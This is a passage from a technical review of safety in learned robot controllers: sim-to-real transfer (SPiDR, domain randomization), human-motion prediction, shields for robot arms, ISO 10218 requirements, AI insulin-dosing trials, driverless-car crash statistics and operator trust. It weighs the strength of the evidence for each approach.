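As and colleagues first tested SPiDR's transfer from one simulator to another on four tasks from the Real-World RL suite, a navigation task from Safety Gym, and the race car, with five training runs per task. In every task except the race car, the test simulator changed parameters that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole or the friction under a foot. SPiDR met the safety constraint on all six tasks. Training on one nominal simulator failed on all six, and so did domain randomization. RAMU, which gives extra weight to models that lead to worse outcomes, performed about as well as SPiDR on the four Real-World RL tasks but violated the constraint on the race car.

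The drawer-opening test lacked this comparison with domain randomization. Both methods had a cost budget, and setting λ to zero turns SPiDR into ordinary domain randomization, so the penalty accounts for the difference between the two methods.

The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. All the policies were trained only in simulation.

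| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | reach a goal between obstacles | follow commands to walk and turn |
| Cost | energy of collisions, and leaving the arena | steps with a joint near the end of its range |
| Trials | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization | met the budget in simulation, far exceeded it on the car | met the budget in simulation, far exceeded it on the robot |
| SPiDR | met the budget | met the budget |

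SPiDR's caution did little to reduce its reward in these experiments. On the race car, it earned more reward than domain randomization, because the domain-randomized policies drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. The safety result held when As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm on the Go1 with PPO.

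RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This is weak evidence against RAMU's way of handling uncertainty. As and colleagues ran it with its default settings and trained it in a single nominal simulator, without domain randomization. They believe this is the main reason it fell, and suggest that combining the two methods could work better.

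To test whether SPiDR does better simply because it is more cautious, regardless of where the simulators disagree, As and colleagues trained policies for the real race car with a lower cost budget and no penalty for disagreement. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the real cost, but the car still exceeded its limit. This result is less conclusive than it looks because the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the zero budget. The paper also doesn't report a comparison with a fixed safety distance around the obstacles, which would have been another simple alternative.

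The way λ is chosen also weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no contact with the real robot. In the recommended procedure, engineers pick values of λ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, try the largest on the robot, and then lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. As and colleagues argue that the first run is already safe if the first λ is large enough, and that later runs only recover performance. But the rule for choosing the first λ doesn't use the bound, so the safety of the first run depends on the engineers' judgement of how good the simulator is.

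### What five or ten trials can establish

A few trials can reveal a large difference. On the Go1, all five policies from separate SPiDR training runs succeeded more often than any of RAMU's five, which is very unlikely to happen by chance alone.

The trials are much weaker evidence of how safe SPiDR is in absolute terms. Ten trials without a fall are compatible with a fall in a quarter of all runs. Five trials cannot establish whether the race car's average cost is within budget, because they can easily miss a rare crash with a high cost. More trials on the same robot would help, but the results would still come from one machine in one laboratory.

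The cost on the Go1 is also an indirect measure of harm. It counts the steps in which a joint enters the outermost part of its range, as a precaution against the legs hitting each other. A policy can exceed the budget for these steps without damaging anything.

### When the simpler controller does as well

In a safe robot learning competition in 2022, teams designed controllers in simulation to fly a tiny quadrotor through a series of gates. The drone's mass was uncertain, and the controller learned the exact position of each gate only from less than half a metre away. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, compared ten simulated and ten real flights for each of the three finalists. The points in the table are those for safety and speed:

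| Team | Method | Hardest simulation | Real drone | Flight time, simulated and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | smooth path with a fixed margin around obstacles | 10 points | 20 points | 11 s, 11 s |
| USTC | path planner and a neural network that estimated the mass | 5 points | 10 points | 12 s, 16 s |
| Ekuflie | predictive control | 20 points | 5 points | 10–11.5 s, 21 s |

H², the team with the simplest method, won. When its drone fell behind the planned path, the controller slowed the plan down until the drone caught up, so it didn't need to know the drone's mass. Ekuflie's controller took too long to compute its commands. This caused no trouble in simulation because the simulator waited for each command, but on the real drone the delay alone made the controller fall back on slower flight.

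H² won overall partly because half of the available points rewarded short computing and learning times. On safety and speed alone, it would have finished last of the three, with 50 points against 60 and 65, but it was still the best on the real drone. The gap between simulation and reality was also unusually small. The organisers ran the drone's own firmware inside the simulator, and in 210 test flights the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. Teetaert and colleagues conclude that safety carried over well for all three teams. A fixed margin is a strong competitor when the simulator is this accurate, and the result doesn't show how the three methods would rank with a worse one.

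The same is true of domain randomization. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) describes policies trained without dynamics randomization for the Laikago, another four-legged robot. They worked on the real robot at several gaits and speeds and withstood common disturbances. Policies trained with some other design choices failed on the robot even with randomization. The paper recommends randomizing only when tests in a second simulator show a need for it.

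Simulation can also understate the benefit of a safety method. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), researchers trained quadrotor controllers in simulation with and without a safety filter, then flew a real drone in a figure of eight five times with each controller. Training with the filter increased the return by a larger proportion on the real drone than in simulation. However, for the real flights, the researchers gave the filter a new model fitted to real flight data.

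### Learning without a hand-built simulator

Engineers can avoid the gap between a physics simulator and the robot by learning the model from the robot's own data. The developers used no physics simulator for the Mini Wheelbot, whose turning depends strongly on its contact with the ground. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the robot needed only 11 minutes of real driving to learn a policy that clearly outperformed a nonlinear predictive controller. The algorithm stops its simulated runs wherever the learned model becomes too uncertain. The comparison tested racing, and the controllers differed in far more than how they treated uncertainty, so it isn't direct evidence that the uncertainty model prevented crashes.

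Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) come closer to a test with and without an uncertainty model in *Offline Robotic World Model*. They trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a larger four-legged robot, inside the five-network model whose error estimates Singh later found too small. They multiplied the networks' disagreement by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. With weights of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With weights of 2 or more, the policies were too cautious to learn well. A weight in between worked best, and Li and colleagues report that a policy trained from recorded data also walked on the real robot. Finding that weight by trial and error on hardware would risk the same failures.

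Checking a learned model before training a policy in it would be safer, but accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to whether the policy will work. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ANYmal model and used a separate, hand-built physics simulator in place of the robot. Singh then briefly retrained 18 copies of the released model on data from that simulator. All 18 predicted the simulated robot's motion better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in 13 of them still failed, although the released model produced policies that walked. Models that Singh trained from scratch produced only policies that fell or stood still.

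One reason for caution is that the recording released with the model contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. A network trained only on this recording has no examples of falls, so a policy trained inside that network can't learn to avoid them. A better check was to take a policy already known to walk and run it inside each model, though this was a secondary result. Singh's study covered one gait on flat ground and did not test a real robot.

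### How well do researchers test claims of transfer?

He and Xu graded the evidence for one main claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. They counted a claim as controlled if the researchers compared conditions that differed only in what they transferred, such as a simulator or a trained policy, and used the same data from the target robot and the same evaluation for each condition.

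| | All claims | Simulation to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 185 | 43 |
| Isolated what was transferred | 145 | 34 |
| Also reported the number of trials or training runs and the spread of results | 15 | 3 |

Most of the researchers therefore ran a suitable comparison, but few published enough to show whether chance could explain the result. Some may have repeated their experiments without reporting how much the results varied. SPiDR reports standard errors across five training runs for its hardware tests, but using real trials to choose λ gave SPiDR an advantage over domain randomization, which has no such setting.

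He and Xu also looked for independent replications, in which a group sharing no author with the original paper reruns the same comparison under closely similar conditions. They found none for any of the 185 claims. One person did the main grading, and the papers were a selection up to July 2026, so the percentages don't describe the whole field and a replication may exist elsewhere. The grades also concern transfer in general, and a controlled comparison of task success can leave out safety.

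## What changes when people are affected by the controller?

Someone who works beside a robot arm, or whose insulin dose a computer calculates, is part of the system that the controller has to predict. Unlike a legged robot's weight, which is the same whether the policy is cautious or reckless, that person's behavior may change when the controller's does.

### Why people are hard to model

People have goals that a robot can't see. Someone crossing a workshop may be heading for the door or for a ringing phone, and data on how people usually walk won't show which. People also differ from one another. Designers can measure a car's brakes, but a drug dose that suits one patient may be dangerous for another.

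The third difficulty is that people react to the controller. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 0.5 m/s and records what pedestrians do. In the four seconds it needs to cover the last 2 m, 95% of them step aside. Its designers then train a faster policy on these recordings. At 2 m/s, the robot covers the same distance in one second, and anyone who needs two or three seconds to notice it and move is still in the way. The pedestrian model learned from the recordings is wrong for the new policy, even though it was accurate for the old one. More recordings of the slow robot would make the designers more confident in the model without correcting the error.

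This also weakens a common test in which researchers record people's movements and replay them around a simulated robot. The replayed people cannot react to the robot by dodging, hesitating or coming closer out of curiosity.

### Allowing for everything, or predicting

A designer who doesn't trust any prediction can allow for everywhere the person could go. If nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, a person will be within 1 m of their present position after half a second and within 10 m after five seconds. A plan that avoids this growing region, called the person's reachable set, is safe whatever the person does, as long as they never exceed 2 m/s.

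Such caution can stop a robot altogether. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that flies at up to 0.25 m/s through an area 3.66 m square, where a person walks at about 1 m/s. The drone needs almost 15 seconds to cross, but the person can reach any point in little more than five. Whether the drone crosses or hovers, it can't avoid every place where the person might be, so a planner that demanded absolute safety would reject every option.

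Fisac and colleagues instead accept a small probability of collision, 1% in their demonstrations, and predict where the person is likely to go. They assume that people tend to take the most direct route to a goal. The probability of a step u is

P(u) = exp( β Q(u) ) / sum of exp( β Q(u′) ) over all possible steps u′

Q(u) is minus the length of the step, minus the distance that would then remain to the goal. Psychologists usually interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who leaves the direct route may have a good reason that the robot doesn't know about.

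Suppose the goal is 5 m ahead and the person can take a 1 m step in any of four directions:

| Next step | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 99.997% | 26% |
| Left | 0.002% | 25% |
| Right | 0.002% | 25% |
| Backwards | almost 0 | 24% |

The robot updates its belief about β after every step, using Bayes' rule. If it starts with even odds between the two values and the person takes three steps towards the goal, its belief in the high value rises to about 98% (assuming the probabilities in the table stay the same from step to step). If the person then steps left to avoid spilt coffee, that belief falls to 0.4%. The predictions then spread out in all directions, so the drone leaves more room. The full method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations so that confidence can recover.

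Fisac and colleagues use a worst-case bound on how far the drone can stray from its plan, but they predict the person's motion with probabilities. The 1% risk limit applies only to the riskiest single moment of a plan, so the risk over the whole flight can be higher. They acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and flew a simulated drone through the replayed recordings. They compared a version that adapted β with two baselines, one that fixed it at 10, which comes close to treating the model of the person as exact, and one that fixed it at 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version stayed farther from them than either baseline and also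 finished sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept a similar distance but finished several seconds sooner. Adapting β therefore improved safety in one of the three situations and speed in two. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people would not react to the drone, but recorded people cannot react, so the replays did not test that assumption. They also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

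Adaptive confidence has a weakness that worst-case sets lack, because the robot becomes cautious only after a person does something its model rated unlikely. Just before the person stepped round the coffee, the confident model gave that step a probability of about 1 in 60,000. A drone 3 m away has time to adjust after such an error, but one at arm's length may not.

### A shield for a robot arm

A robot arm has an advantage over a drone because it can stop and hold still. If designers count a stationary arm as safe, they only need to know where a person could be until the arm stops. If the arm stops in 0.3 seconds, a person moving at 2 m/s can cover only 0.6 m in that time, which makes the worst-case approach practical.

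Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a safety filter on this idea, which they call a shield. The policy chooses a new target position for the arm's six joints five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second and repeats these steps:

1. **Plan a stop.** Take the next short piece of the movement that the policy wants, and add a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path.
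2. **Bound the person.** Start from the measured position of each body part, allow for measurement error, and find everywhere it could be until the arm is at rest if it moves at up to 2 m/s in any direction.
3. **Bound the arm.** Find the space that each part of the arm would sweep through in the same time.
4. **Compare.** If the person and the arm cannot meet before the arm is at rest, carry out the short piece of movement.
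5. **Otherwise brake.** Carry out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

The arm starts at rest, and the shield approves each movement together with a way to stop. As in predictive control, the shield therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on, however badly the policy behaves, even while it is still learning.

Thumm and Althoff trained the same algorithm with and without the shield. Their simulator replayed the recorded movements of a person walking up to the table and using a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. In the other, the person stood in the direct path to the goal.

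| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: episodes where the moving arm hit the person | about 20% | none |
| Random goals: episodes where the arm reached its goal, at the end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the way: episodes where the moving arm hit the person | nearly all at first, about 25% later | none |
| Person in the way: reaching the goal | did not learn to get round the person | learned to get round the person |

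The shield made the harder task learnable, because a collision ends the episode and an agent that keeps colliding never explores the space beyond the person. A large penalty for collisions didn't help the unshielded agent. With the shield, the person still walked into the stationary arm in about 10% of the random-goal episodes, but these contacts do not count as violations.

Thumm and Althoff compared a shield with no shield. They did not test a shield that trusted a single predicted movement, so the results don't show how many collisions came from ignoring uncertainty about the person. They used only one recording, although they varied its position and starting time.

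Emergency braking has drawbacks, including abrupt movements. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) propose replacing or adjusting the policy's action whenever it might lead to an emergency stop. Combined with provably safe reinforcement learning, this method had no safety violations and few emergency interventions on a human–robot task and a standard benchmark.

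### How much caution costs

Stopping before every possible contact is unnecessarily strict, because a slow, light touch does no harm. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) therefore let the arm keep moving near people if its energy at contact would stay below the injury limit for the body part it might hit. Their SARA shield also checks whether the arm could trap that body part, for instance between the gripper and the table. A hand that can move away tolerates a much harder knock from an edged tool than a trapped hand does, so they use limits of 0.375 J for a free hand and 0.02 J for a trapped one.

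To measure the cost of different safety rules, they recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated how far an arm would have got through its normal movement under each rule. The figures are for a blunt gripper:

| Rule | Share of the movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
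| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as a possible trap | 82.3% |
| Full SARA shield | 92.6% |

The fixed stop zone and the full SARA shield both have a proof of safety under the same assumptions, but the stop zone left the arm almost useless, while SARA reduced its movement by about 7%. Most of the difference comes from SARA's better information. The stop zone uses only a distance, whereas SARA uses the position of each body part, the arm's speed and the kind of contact that is possible.

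The people in the recordings worked beside an arm that was switched off, so they had no reason to react to it. Thumm and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a real, moving arm. SARA completed 93.7% of the movement and the stop-at-the-last-moment rule completed 55.9%, close to the simulated figures. In this case, people's reactions to the moving arm made little difference to its efficiency.

To check the contact limits, the researchers had the arm press against a force sensor in place of a trapped body part, five times for each of five body parts and four tool shapes. No force exceeded its limit. The researchers gave the shield the position of the "body part", so the test didn't include errors in tracking a person. The arm also followed a set pick-and-place routine instead of a learned policy. Together with the 2022 results, the evidence covers learned policies in simulation and a shielded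 but scripted arm in a supervised laboratory, but not unsupervised work.

The proofs depend on assumptions about people as well as machines. The 2024 shield assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s and that a motion-capture system reports every position within a known error and delay. Someone who trips and throws out an arm could exceed 1.6 m/s.

### What the robot standards require

Companies that install robot arms usually follow ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2025 edition details two approaches that match the two shields. One keeps the robot far enough from people to stop in time, and the other limits the force of any contact.

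For the first approach, the formulas for the separation distance are now a binding part of the standard. They account for the speed of the person and the reaction time of the system. A related standard for positioning safety devices, ISO 13855:2024, shows the principle. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, gives its formula as

S = K T + D + Z

where K is the speed at which a person or body part approaches and T is the time the machine needs to react and stop. D and Z are extra distances, for example for how far someone can reach past a sensor before it responds. With K = 2 m/s and T = 0.5 seconds, the first term alone is 1 m. This is why fixed zones are so large, and why an arm that can stop faster may work closer to people.

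The second approach uses force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The table of limits is officially guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues explain that the main text refers to it and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. The standard also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. It defines "reduced speed" as at most 250 mm/s.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k between two masses, the effective mass of the robot, m_R, and that of the body part, m_H. The spring must absorb the energy of the impact without exceeding the permitted force F, which gives

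highest safe speed = (F / √k) × √( 1/m_R + 1/m_H )

For a hand, the energy limit F²/(2k) is 0.49 J. If an arm has an effective mass of 4.26 kg, as in one of the SARA tests, and hits a 0.6 kg hand that is free to recoil, the highest safe speed is 1.37 m/s. A trapped hand behaves as though its mass were infinite, which lowers the safe speed to 0.48 m/s. An engineer who used the first figure for a trapped hand would allow about eight times the permitted energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that the ISO method has different force limits for brief and sustained contact but doesn't change the masses for a trapped body part, and they recommend that it should.

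The limits are themselves uncertain. According to Zanella and colleagues, they come largely from a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The sample included no children or frail people. For impacts shorter than half a second, the standard permits at least twice as much force. Thumm and colleagues also criticise the rule that contact is safe below 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the same 4.26 kg carries 0.13 J, which exceeds the 0.11 J limit for blunt contact with the face and is more than six times the limit they use for sharp-edged contact with a trapped hand.

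Installers choose where to measure contact forces by judging where the robot might hit someone, but a policy that keeps learning can find new paths with new points of contact. A shield that limits the arm's energy everywhere suits such a policy better than a one-off list of measurements. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) pursues a similar aim with barrier functions. Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robots themselves, excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public, so complying with it is not evidence that a robot is safe in a home or hospital.

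### Insulin for patients who differ

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves glucose high, which causes damage over years, while too much can make a patient lose consciousness within hours. The usual target range is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers an average patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L, and a patient starts at 12. A controller that aims for 7 and assumes every patient responds like the average one gives 2.5 units. If the patient is twice as sensitive as average, glucose falls to 2, which is dangerously low. A controller that allows for such patients might give 2 units. The sensitive patient then ends at 4 and the average one at 8, both within the target range. Feedback can't fully correct an overdose because the controller can't remove insulin after injecting it, so the patient has to eat sugar or get help.

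Trial and error on patients would be unacceptable, so researchers often begin with simulated ones. A simulated patient is a set of equations for how carbohydrates reach the blood, how quickly the body absorbs insulin and how strongly glucose responds. Changing the parameters produces a different patient, so a group of simulated patients is similar to the set of simulators in domain randomization.

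The review *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* describes a comparison on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin. The baselines were a standard plan of background and mealtime doses, and PID control, which sets the dose from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Reinforcement learning cut the median risk score from 8.34 to 4.24, and the total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. Risk fell by a further 24% on average as mealtimes became more predictable. These are very large improvements, but the total doesn't show how the remaining six days were divided among the patients. If one patient had all six, the controller would be unsafe for that person. The simulation also includes only the eating patterns and illnesses that its programmers built in.

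Other researchers learn the patient model from hospital records, where the data again depend on the policy that chose the doses. Doctors give more insulin to patients with high glucose, so large doses appear alongside high readings. A model that doesn't account for this could predict that insulin raises glucose. Even with that correction, the records contain little information about doses that doctors avoid.

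*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a patient model on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its blood glucose predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, so a patient predicted to be at 6.0 could actually be at 3.9, the bottom of the target range. The policy learned partly by trial and error on this model and partly by imitating doctors, which was meant to keep its insulin doses within a reasonable range. Imitation is a sensible precaution against model error, but it doesn't measure that error. On 40 past cases, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

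A policy can look good on records from one place and less so on records from others. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a system trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward was higher than the doctors' by 1.29 points on test patients from the same source and by 0.39 points on an external group of 649 patients. Both figures are estimates, based on past records, of what would have happened if the system had chosen the treatment.

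### What happened when patients received the doses

Wang and colleagues went on to treat 16 hospital patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger trial that randomly assigned patients to an AI dosing system or to doctors with more than ten years' experience.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
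|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16, in one hospital | 149, in three hospitals |
| Comparison group | none | 74 patients whose doctors set the dose |
| Length of treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Time in the target range | 61% on the first day, 86% on the last | 76.4% with the software, 73.6% with doctors |
| Severe episodes of low glucose | none | none in either group |
| Recommendations that doctors adopted | 90.2% | 98.9% |

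The smaller trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the software caused the improvement. Patients admitted because their glucose is badly controlled would probably improve under any competent treatment, and they also get regular hospital meals.

The randomised trial is much stronger evidence. The difference of 2.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to count the software as "not inferior" if it was less than 6 points worse, and it met this standard. The interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the software was better. It also may not be a test of reinforcement learning, because Ying and colleagues describe their software only as AI-based.

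Both trials were too small to rule out rare harm. None of the 75 patients assigned to the software had a severe episode, but that result is compatible with a risk of up to 3.9% per five-day stay. For 16 patients, the limit is 17%. All the patients were in hospital, where staff control the meals and can respond to low glucose. Ying and colleagues also excluded patients with acute complications or severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

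Most importantly, doctors could reject any dose, so the trials tested the software and a doctor together. Neither trial provides evidence about unsupervised dosing, and the near-perfect comparison on 30 simulated patients can't substitute for that evidence.

### Driverless cars

Driving is different because a large record of unsupervised use exists. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports more than 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026 with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

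| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% |

If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. A count that small is statistically uncertain, but not enough to overturn the result. Even if Waymo's long-run average for this distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 84%.

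Waymo has an interest in these figures, so an independent check matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes, the reduction was 68% overall, but it was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. A controller's safety record in one city may therefore not predict its record in another.

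The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. The results therefore don't apply to motorways or unmapped country roads.

Such figures would be hard to predict in simulation, because a crash usually involves someone else's reaction. Real crash data include those reactions. But if engineers replay recorded traffic around a simulated car, the driver behind can't brake when the car slows down. If they simulate drivers who react, the result depends on how those drivers are modelled. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, and in simulation 1 following driver in 10,000 fails to stop. The simulator predicts one rear-end crash every 10 million miles. If the true figure is 1 driver in 2,000, there will be one every 2 million miles, even if the car itself was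 simulated perfectly.

The crash figures compare a complete service, including its sensors, maps, software and choice of roads, with human drivers. They are strong evidence that an automated system can drive more safely than people under these conditions. But they don't include a comparison with the same car using a planner that ignores model error, or identify which control methods the cars use, so they don't support Gaussian processes, robust training or any other particular way of handling uncertainty.

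### Operators who trust too little or too much

Many of these systems depend on a person who can overrule them or whom they can overrule. They work better if that person trusts them when they are right and doubts them when they are wrong.

Operators learn to distrust a safety filter that intervenes needlessly. Suppose 10 of a robot's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the filter stops all of them but also stops 2% of the harmless ones. About 200 of its 210 interventions, or 95%, are then unnecessary. An operator who sees the robot halt repeatedly for no visible reason may start to look for a way around the filter. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes new guidance on preventing workers from bypassing safeguards. A less cautious filter may therefore be safer in practice if workers leave it switched on. The SARA shield's efficiency would then matter for safety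 as well as productivity, though that study did not measure what workers did when a rule annoyed them.

Too much trust is harder to notice. Zanella and colleagues warn that people may assume a "collaborative" robot is safe by design and neglect the controls a particular job needs. Even a rounded, lightweight arm becomes dangerous when someone fits a blade to it. For this reason, the 2025 standard uses "collaborative" only for a complete application, not for a robot.

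Doctors in the insulin trials had to approve every dose, but approval can become a habit. In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues with 20 patients, the share of the software's plans that doctors adopted rose to 77.5% when they reviewed the plans again at least two weeks later. The researchers interpret the increase as growing trust. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The other eight may have been the only poor ones, or the doctors may have stopped checking closely. Adoption rates can't show which explanation is right, and neither can satisfaction scores, which were high in both trials.

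Researchers could test how well doctors catch dangerous doses by giving them simulated cases in which some of the recommended doses are deliberately wrong. If doctors caught 19 out of 20 dangerous doses, their supervision would remove 95% of the risk from those doses. If they caught only 2 out of 20, a trial with "human oversight" would protect patients only slightly more than a trial of the software alone, and much less than its design suggests.
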